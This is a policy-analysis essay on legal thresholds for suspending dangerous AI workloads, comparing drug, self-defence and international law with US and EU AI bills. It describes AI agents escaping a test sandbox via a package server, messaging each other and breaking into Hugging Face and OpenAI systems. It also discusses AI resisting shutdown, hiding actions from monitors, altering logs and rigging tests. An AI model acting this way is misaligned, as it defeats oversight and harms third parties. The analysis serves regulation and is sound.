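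The 2016 definition was still law in May 2026, according to a legal database of the U.S. Code. A Senate bill to repeal the Act's changes, listed in BillTrack50's *US S1960* (2017), died at the end of 2018. The *DEA Enforcement and Authority Act of 2021*, a bill to clarify the suspension standard, did not advance past introduction.

### Evidence takes time, and delay weakens the claim

*Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) illustrates a problem for any law that requires both solid evidence and an immediate threat. The DEA investigated SmartCareRx, an Orlando pharmacy, for about a year. In December 2025, more than four months after closing the investigation, it ordered the pharmacy's immediate suspension, alleging that the pharmacy had filled hundreds of opioid prescriptions for about forty fictitious patients.

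The court found that the DEA had probably acted unlawfully, partly because it never explained how an imminent danger could wait four months. The court cited a 1976 decision in which an appeals court criticised an unexplained delay of about seven months. The evidence also had other problems. The DEA inferred that an employee had handed over opioids in the car park on 14 March, but by its own account the pharmacy did not buy those opioids until 18 March. The DEA also identified the supposedly fictitious patients only by their initials, which made it hard for the pharmacy to show that they existed.

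Three months after the suspension, the DEA had not scheduled the hearing its own rules provided for. The court still let it keep the suspension for the three drugs at the centre of the case, but allowed the pharmacy to resume business in all other controlled drugs until the DEA made a final decision.

The same former acting head of the DEA, Robert Patterson, had told Horowitz's office years earlier that he thought the agency could not meet the 2016 standard if the harm had happened a year before an investigator brought the case to the lawyers. An investigator who acts early may have too little evidence, but waiting for more makes the danger look less urgent. A suspension law could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to explain any delay and by recognizing that new evidence can make an old danger look more serious. Otherwise agencies and providers would have a reason to avoid careful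 investigation.

### Whether this is the last chance to act

Timing matters mainly because a distant danger usually leaves time for a better remedy. If there is time to call the police, get a court order or finish an investigation, drastic action isn't necessary yet. On this view, imminence is only a rough substitute for necessity, and the underlying question is whether a later response would still work.

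Force can be necessary before a threat is imminent. In 1985 Judy Norman, whose husband had abused and threatened her for years, shot him while he slept. North Carolina's highest court held in State v. Norman (1989) that she could not rely on self-defence, because she had not faced an imminent threat. Critics of such rulings argue that a weaker person may be unable to defend herself once the attack begins. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, partly adopts that view by making the test whether the defender believed that force was "immediately necessary".

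International lawyers have had a similar argument about when a state may strike first. It goes back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had supplied rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a "necessity of self-defence" that was instant and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation. Even in this strict formula, "instant" describes the need to act rather than the threatened attack.

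Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, offered a looser approach for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. Daniel Bethlehem had been the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office. He proposed judging imminence by several factors:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern
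- the likely scale of the harm
- whether there would be later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to others

A state would need a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack was imminent, but it would not need to know where the attack would happen or exactly what form it would take. The factors for judging imminence include probability and severity, and only one of them is strictly about time. None has a minimum, so a government could argue that an unlikely attack is imminent because it would be terrible.

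The Tallinn Manual (2013), a study by international lawyers of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, has a narrower test, the "last window of opportunity". A state may strike first only if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Acquiring the means to attack does not by itself justify a first strike against the state that acquired them.

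Bethlehem's article drew several replies. Wilmshurst and Wood, both former legal advisers at the Foreign Office, referred to the Chatham House Principles, which Wilmshurst had published. The Principles also tie imminence to necessity, but they warn of abuse and call for good faith and sound evidence. Rona and Wala (2013), lawyers at the campaign group Human Rights First, raised the right to life and the process a state owes people before killing them. Another complaint was that Bethlehem had mistaken the views of powerful states for the practice of all states.

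The debate has continued over Israel's 12-day war with Iran in 2025. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, applied Bethlehem's factors and found that they were met. It cited Iran's record of violence through allied groups, the catastrophic scale of a nuclear attack and the lack of a later chance to act with less collateral damage. Other international lawyers disagreed because they saw insufficient evidence that Iran had decided to make such an attack.

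That disagreement illustrates the main objection to a last-chance test, that it allows action on speculation. When an attack is close, observers can usually see signs of it, such as troops gathering at a border or a program trying passwords on a login page. Cases that meet a strict imminence requirement therefore tend to have observable evidence, even though the requirement is not itself a standard of evidence. A last-chance test instead depends on predicting that the harm will come and that no later response would stop it. If the feared harm is grave enough and its date unknown, almost any day can look like the last chance to prevent it.

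Whoever applies the test can also influence its result. A compute provider that could not block an individual job's connections and had no staff on duty at weekends would reach its last chance to act earlier than a well-prepared competitor. Its poor preparation would therefore give it more freedom to suspend customers.

Still, the objection is weaker against a suspension than against a military strike, because a suspension is mostly reversible and gives investigators time to check the predictions. Suspensions nevertheless need a separate standard of certainty. A workable rule might require reasonable grounds to believe both that the danger exists and that waiting would probably mean losing the chance to stop it. The second belief should rest on something observable, such as a transfer in progress or a scheduled release.

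### Agents that are already attacking

In the worked case, asking whether the danger is imminent helps very little at hour 0. The harm is already happening if the agents are breaking into other networks, and no harm is coming if they are collecting public web pages. All the doubt is about whether the danger is real, and the phrase "imminent danger" doesn't address that.

The result therefore depends on the words around "imminent". Under wording like the waste law's "may present", the unexplained traffic would probably be enough for the provider to suspend the job at hour 0. "Could reasonably be expected" would probably require more, such as repeated password attempts. A "substantial likelihood" would be hard to show before the victim's report at hour 6. If the law also required the same type of harm as the workplace and mine laws, even a confirmed intrusion would not justify suspension unless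 it could kill or seriously injure someone.

A last-chance test, which allows suspension only when the provider may not get another chance to stop the job, might delay the suspension. At hour 0 the provider can block the suspicious connections and keep watching, so it will probably have another chance. It may not if the agents start sending the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a server the provider does not control. Once a copy is running there, stopping the original job won't stop the system. The transfer might be an ordinary backup, but the provider could pause only the transfer for an hour while it asks the customer.

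Once the job is paused, the customer might argue, as in the Denver airport case, that nothing dangerous is happening any more. The 2016 drug law avoids this problem by defining imminent danger by what would happen without the suspension. A law on AI workloads should do the same, or a successful suspension would undermine its own legal basis. Under that definition, the day 3 forensic report would help the provider, because agents that broke in without instructions could do it again if the job resumed.

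If the provider instead leaves the job running from hour 6 to day 3 while it waits for the report, it is open to the criticism the court made of the DEA. The three-week evaluation creates the same problem only if the job keeps running during it.

### A capable model that has done nothing

Suppose a customer's own tests show that its model could black out a regional power grid without human help. The customer runs the model on rented hardware as an internal tool. The model has not attacked anything, and nobody has asked it to.

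Mine law suggests that a danger can be imminent before anything has gone wrong. If gas has built up around a machine that throws sparks, an inspector does not have to wait for an explosion. But the inspector has evidence of both the gas and the sparks. The tests on the model are evidence only that it is capable of attacking a grid, which corresponds to the gas. The equivalent of the sparks would be a network connection through which the model could act, together with either a user who wants to attack a grid or a tendency of the model to do so unprompted.

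Without evidence of either, the model would probably not meet the workplace and mine tests for imminent danger, and it would certainly struggle to meet the drug law's "substantial likelihood" standard. It might meet the waste law's wording, since the capability exists now and the harm may come later. But that reading would also cover any sufficiently capable model, including many that their developers tightly control, so it would be a poor basis for an emergency power. Having the means to attack would also not be enough under the Tallinn Manual's approach.

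While the model stays on the provider's hardware, the last-chance test is also not met, because the provider could stop the model tomorrow as easily as today. If the customer planned to publish the weights at noon on Friday, however, the provider's last chance to stop it would be before then, even if the first attack were a year away. After publication, anyone could download a copy, and no provider could recall them all.

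Imminence and necessity differ most in this case, and the worry about speculation is most serious. The tests are evidence of what the model can do, but the harm depends on what unknown people would do with it and on whether grid operators would fix their weaknesses first. Stopping the whole job would be hard to justify on that evidence, but blocking the upload for a few days would be easier to defend, and the customer could keep using the model while someone repeated the tests.

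## The thresholds written into AI laws and bills

Lawmakers have so far been more willing to require AI developers to disclose dangers than to let anyone halt a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, should write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union has gone further and can restrict a model. Several bills in the US Congress would create an emergency power to stop a model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

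### Duties to report and powers to halt

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law gives officials emergency power to stop the model.

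Most of the incidents these laws cover also involve actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the state laws with an early federal draft that did not require death, injury or property loss. If a model escaped its developer's control in California and injured nobody, the developer would usually have nothing to report. The state laws make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

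California may go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Requiring a shutdown plan is different from having the power to order a shutdown, and a plan needs its own threshold for when the company must use it.

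The EU's AI Act requires more evidence for more severe measures. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may alert the European Commission's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must set out its facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it may request safety measures if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from a very capable model and could spread widely through the economy or society. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

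This is close to the Canadian distinction between suspicion and belief. Oddly, though, the "serious and substantiated concern" standard applies only to requests for safety measures. For the harsher step of withdrawing a model, Article 93 requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, though the article doesn't explicitly require it.

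The bigger difficulty in an emergency is speed. The Commission's strongest evidence comes from an evaluation, and the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. The procedure suits a risky product already on the market better than a workload being used in an ongoing attack.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 the same day, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte, a Republican, had negotiated with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI, a legal research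 institute, reports that Trahan decided to support that draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Senate was working on its own version by September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators of both parties might introduce a bill within days. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

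By December the main proposals had changed again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills, and the September draft is not among them:

- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
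- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is Trahan's bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

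The SAFE sponsors have described their emergency trigger only broadly. Jacobs promised a "targeted" authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This describes how grave and imminent the harm must be, but not how sure the Secretary must be. Evaluators who already work inside a company could give the Secretary much better evidence than an incident report would. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the power to halt models would start almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months, so the Secretary might have no evaluators to rely on during that time.

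Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, shifts the burden of evidence from the official to the developer, because an unapproved model stays unreleased even without evidence against it. An official who wants to halt an approved model that is already running still needs an evidentiary threshold.

The July bills, Anthropic's draft and the EU's AI Act differ on the five questions that any threshold must settle. The last row of the table adds a sixth question about which companies must obey. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the procedure in Anthropic's draft.

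| Question | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, on Commerce's petition | European Commission |
| How sure? | Secretary "determines"; no stated standard | "Preliminary determination", then a written finding | Court decides "without deference" | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safety measures |
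| Sure of what? | A listed incident "has occurred" | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The model presents an imminent risk of catastrophe | The model presents a systemic risk at EU level |
| How grave, how soon? | Often no harm needed, but the incident must be in the past | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; risk "present or impending" | Same figures; risk must be imminent | Significant effects across the EU; no deadline |
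| Who checks afterwards? | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court once the order is final | The court has already checked | EU courts |
| Who must obey? | Large companies that operate and sell the AI | The developer, and anyone who knowingly takes part | The developer | The model's developer |

### A past incident or a future risk

The past tense in the Kill Switch Act looks like a severe limit. The Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a prediction of disaster is not enough. But most of the listed incidents are warning signs rather than disasters:

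- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

Only the last item requires harm. The item on unintended goals is very broad, because AI systems often do things nobody intended. A coding assistant that rigged its own tests to pass them would arguably qualify. The main limit is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would presumably rule out shutting down a national service over a rigged test.

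Some of the bill's supporters describe a different threshold. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, the words "credible risk" appear only in a passage about companies' technical capabilities. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle, restrict, suspend or shut down a system when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. The government could not issue an emergency order based on a credible risk alone.

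The FRONTIER Act instead uses a forward-looking definition. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to mass casualties or huge losses. The model must do so by helping someone build or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

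Read literally, these definitions require the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. The model that could black out a regional power grid has never attacked anything, but if there is a material risk today that it will someday cause a blackout, that risk is "present", even if the blackout is years away. On this reading, the definition is about as loose as the "may present" wording in hazardous-waste law, and could cover many capable models that their developers control well. A court might insist that "imminent" adds a further requirement, but the definition offers little support for that reading.

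The definition also requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident", which makes it narrower than it looks. FPF noted that the earlier federal draft did not specify this. If agents break into 300 companies and cost each $5 million, the total is $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 300 separate incidents. A judge might reasonably treat one campaign by one system as a single incident, but a dispute over the question could delay action in an emergency.

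The two July bills therefore leave different gaps. The Kill Switch Act lets an official act against a fairly weak system that resists being turned off, but not against a very dangerous one that has not misbehaved. FRONTIER covers the dangerous system, but covers the weak one only if its resistance makes a catastrophe foreseeable.

### When a test gets out

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because companies should be able to test whether a model resists shutdown without risking a government order each time it does. But in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, and Lieu's office cites that incident as a reason for the bill.

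The best argument that the incident would have qualified is that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", and the environment was plainly no longer controlled once the model was inside another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the test had gone badly but was still running, and that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments.

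The bill probably covers the incident, because a court should give some weight to the sponsors' stated purpose and would probably be reluctant to treat an unwitting company as part of OpenAI's test. But that is too uncertain a basis for an order that has to be issued the same night. One added sentence could fix the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

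Even then, the Secretary would have to show that the hacking was a covered incident. If the model hacked to complete the task OpenAI had given it, the company could argue that the goal was intended. The Secretary would do better to rely on another of the bill's examples, a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission.

The FRONTIER Act has more careful rules for tests, at least for reporting. Its list of critical safety incidents excludes deception that a developer's evaluation was designed to elicit. It has no such exclusion for loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape. An emergency order would be harder to justify because the government would need to identify a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

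### How much evidence the Secretary would need

The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of evidence for its central decision, which is whether an incident has occurred. The Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" this after a required consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could do so on anything from a plausible report to near certainty. The incident must already have occurred, which helps somewhat because past events usually leave logs or witnesses. It is much harder to establish that a system hid an "intention" than that it ignored a shutdown command.

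The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of order, provisional and final. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

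This is a sensible way to use weak early evidence, since the government has to replace it with stronger evidence or let the order lapse. The Secretary must also lift an order once the model would not present an imminent catastrophic risk "if the order were rescinded". As under the 2016 drug law, it is therefore not enough that the pause itself is preventing the risk.

If the developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use the same words for suspending a contractor. In those rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. A judge who adopted that meaning would apply a standard close to reasonable grounds to believe. The definition doesn't match the bill exactly, since it covers past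 conduct and the bill is about future risk.

The claim that the evidence must support matters more than the name of the evidentiary standard. Suppose the Secretary thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can disable a grid, and a 5 percent chance that someone would use it that way if it can. The chance of a blackout is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent. The Secretary could have adequate evidence for both estimates and still expect no blackout. Whether 2.5 percent is a "material" risk presumably depends on how many people would die. The bill sets no minimum, so an official could apply its wording in good faith to a very small chance of a very large disaster.

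Outside auditors would supply some of the evidence. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill largely protects these auditors from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe they failed to prevent, but it doesn't clearly protect them from a developer's claim that a mistaken referral cost it a month's revenue. An auditor can still lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. If Congress wants early warnings, it should also protect auditors who make honest referrals.

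### A cabinet secretary or a judge

Anthropic's draft has nearly the same trigger as the FRONTIER Act. A court would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the Act, the draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked. Its petition would have to make a detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

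Critics reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He is partly right that this omission is strange, since judges deciding ordinary injunctions consider the harm on both sides. But a court that reached this step would already have found an imminent risk of mass casualties, so it would very likely consider that harm anyway.

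The lack of deference is a more serious obstacle. A judge with no technical training would have to form an independent view of what a model can do, possibly overnight, with the developer's experts on the other side. The Cardinal Health case shows how this could go wrong, since a judge blocked the DEA's suspension until the agency produced evidence it had initially withheld. The draft might also leave Commerce with weak evidence, because the evaluators need no licence and can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

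There is a case for involving a judge, though. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, so a company halted under them may never get a ruling on whether its model was dangerous. Hashim thinks the draft reflects that experience and calls it the work of a company protecting itself from "a capricious executive branch". Even if the company's reasons are selfish, others need the safeguard too. Workplace-safety law already requires a federal court order to stop dangerous work, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

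The critics also attacked the draft's treatment of the states. The draft would override laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that getting a court to block a model would then be harder than it is under existing law. The July FRONTIER text would override less state law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would override new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state could apparently still create its own emergency power to halt a model.

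Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. A more precise clause on state law would not settle the central dispute over who decides and whether the court defers.

The FRONTIER Act errs in the opposite direction. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary picks, has another 30 days to decide. In the meantime, a court may review the order only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. If the Secretary halted a model for 45 days and let the order expire without issuing a final one, it seems that no court could ever decide whether the facts supported it.

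Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the right evidence and explained the decision, not whether the decision was correct. Under FRONTIER, then, a developer would get a deferential review after weeks offline, while under Anthropic's draft it would get an independent decision before any halt.

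Something between them would be better. The government could suspend a workload for a few days before having to persuade an outside judge that it had reasonable grounds. The hearing would have to be prompt, as Barry v. Barchi requires.

The Kill Switch Act is faster but gives the company weaker protections. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is treated as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't make orders expire or require the Secretary to lift them when the danger has passed, and it has no equivalent of FRONTIER's fresh finding every 90 days. The company must preserve the model's weights, so a restart is at least possible.

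FRONTIER would also stop officials from using another law to avoid its threshold. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is valuable because the threshold would achieve little if the government could halt the same model under an export regulation. But the rule applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the action, so an official who cited foreign competition instead might get around it.

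### Which companies would have to obey

Almost all of these texts are about developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on the companies that build frontier models, and Anthropic's draft is aimed at the same companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, so a company that only rents out chips is not a provider. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills as rules for AI companies and their models.

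The Kill Switch Act could reach some cloud companies, but not for every workload. A "covered entity" must meet three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that includes one.
- It makes that AI available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

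The AI must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A big cloud company that sells access to a frontier model could easily meet all three conditions for that model. If it only rents chips to a customer who brings its own model, it probably doesn't "operate" the AI or make it available to anyone, and the rent it collects may not count as revenue from the technology. Homeland Security could change the definition by rule, so Congress might leave this question to the agency, but it would be better to answer it in the bill.

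An emergency order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act can also reach compute providers. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who has "actual notice" of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the activity it suspends. A provider that knew about an order and kept running the developer's suspended training job would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation and, if the violation was willful, up to 10 years in prison.

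This route doesn't reach a stranger who downloads a model's published weights and runs a copy on rented chips. An order against the developer would cover the model, but neither the stranger nor the stranger's compute provider is acting in concert with the developer. The developer also has no way to stop that copy.

None of this protects a provider that suspends a job before any order exists. Neither July bill's emergency section contains anything like the good-faith defence that Verizon used. The provider would still depend on its contract with the customer, including any limits on liability.

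### The 4,000 accelerators

In the worked case, these texts would be of little use in the first six hours. At hour 0 there are only unexplained connections, so the Secretary of Homeland Security has no incident to cite. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could in principle make a preliminary determination, but only with some reason to think the traffic could lead to a catastrophe, and contact with dozens of organisations does not by itself provide one.

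The intrusion confirmed at hour 6 is a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act only if it causes enormous harm or the system is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The customer's clean logs might now be evidence against the agents. If the agents altered the logs to hide the intrusion, they concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, which is a covered incident even if it causes no harm. Someone would have to show that the agents altered the logs, and that the customer hadn't simply failed to record the traffic.

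By day 3 the forensic report probably satisfies the bill, because agents that attacked other networks without instructions were presumably pursuing an unintended goal. But by then the Secretary may have no one useful to order. A customer that uses its agents only internally doesn't make the technology available to anyone else, and a customer of this size may earn far less than $500 million from it. The compute provider is probably not covered either. The Secretary could order the original developer to cut the customer off if the developer serves the model from its own computers, but that wouldn't stop a copy running on the customer's rented chips.

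FRONTIER has no revenue test for its emergency orders, but it applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If each of the 4,000 accelerators did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the customer would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) seconds, or about 290 days, to train such a model on them. The customer is more likely running a model that someone else trained. If it has fine-tuned that model, it may still count as a developer, because the bill counts the operations used in the original training as well as those used in later modifications.

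The FRONTIER Act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, so the forensic report would establish the type of conduct. The Secretary would still need evidence that the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Access to several hospitals' systems might be enough, but access to a few dozen retailers' systems probably would not, even though the agents are plainly out of control and the victims want them stopped.

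If the Secretary issued an order and sent the compute provider a copy, the provider would only have to judge whether the order was genuine and whether this customer's job was part of the activity named in the order. It would no longer have to judge whether the traffic justified a suspension.

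## What can be learned about a model's danger in hours, days and weeks

The earliest evidence available to anyone deciding on a suspension is about what the job has done, such as which networks it has contacted. Evidence about what the model can do and is inclined to do takes much longer to gather, and the customer or the developer usually holds most of it.

| Arrives within | Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
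|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Network traffic and resource use | Compute provider | The job is behaving unusually, and towards whom | Whether the unusual behaviour is harmful |
| Hours | Account records | Compute provider | Who is paying, and whether a thief may have taken over the account | What the job is for |
| Hours | Victims' reports | The victims | An intrusion has happened | Whether a person directed it |
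| Days | Logs and transcripts of the agents' work | Customer, sometimes the developer | What the agents did, and often whether anyone told them to | Whether the records are complete, and whether it would happen again |
| Days | The developer's account | Developer | Which model it was and which safeguards were on | Anything the developer has overlooked or prefers not to say |
| Weeks | Capability evaluations | Developer, outside evaluators | Some things the model can do | What it could do with more help or more effort |
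| Weeks | Alignment evaluations | Developer, outside evaluators | How often the model misbehaves in the settings tested | How it behaves in other settings |

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

For billing, a compute provider has to record who the customer is, how many chips the job uses and for how long. It also monitors power, heat and how hard each chip is working as part of running its business. The provider can often use these measurements to tell training from running a finished model, because chips that train a model together exchange data in regular bursts, while the activity of chips that serve users rises and falls with demand. But it can't use them to tell agents that write code from agents that break into hospital computer systems, since both do much the same kind of computation.

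Network records are more useful. A flow record lists the two addresses in a connection, the port (which roughly indicates the type of service), the time and the amount of data, but not the contents. That is enough to spot scanning or a burst of connections to login services.

The size of an outbound transfer can be a clue that it contains a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it at 10 gigabits a second would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An alarm on large outbound transfers could therefore detect the copying, but whoever received the alarm would have only minutes to act.

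The provider also logs administrative requests from the customer's account, such as requests to create machines, issue keys or add an administrator. A sudden burst of these requests may mean that a person or an agent has taken control of the account.

Most internet traffic is encrypted, which hides the contents but leaves the addresses visible. If a customer sends everything through a relay, though, the provider sees only the relay's address. In the worked case, the provider would then lose its main evidence at hour 0, the list of organisations that the agents are contacting.

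On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's staff could technically read a job's memory, although contracts and privacy law limit when they may. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts that memory with keys the provider doesn't have, so even someone who controls the host machine can't read the model or its prompts. Customers have good reasons to want this, such as protecting medical records, so a provider shouldn't treat the use of confidential computing as suspicious.

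Confidential computing leaves traffic flows, power use and the number of chips visible to the provider. It can also add some evidence, because the hardware can sign a statement of which software it loaded (attestation). A customer could use this statement to show that a particular monitoring program was present when the job started, but not what the agents did afterwards. A provider could therefore still apply a suspension rule based on outward conduct to a confidential job, but could almost never meet a rule that required evidence about the model or its prompts.

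### Who knew what in July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published accounts of it. In a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI said it had been testing how well two models could exploit software flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. But the agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet.

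| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during other research work | At around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
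| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had taken over | Responders found the takeover on 5 July, took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion early in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
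| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies compared evidence and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement |

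OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June its responders correctly linked the scanning to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were using the package server to pass messages and move around the network. The responders also had a plausible innocent explanation, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. More evidence might not have changed the decision, because the responders apparently had no rule that agents straying from their assigned task was sufficient reason to stop. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

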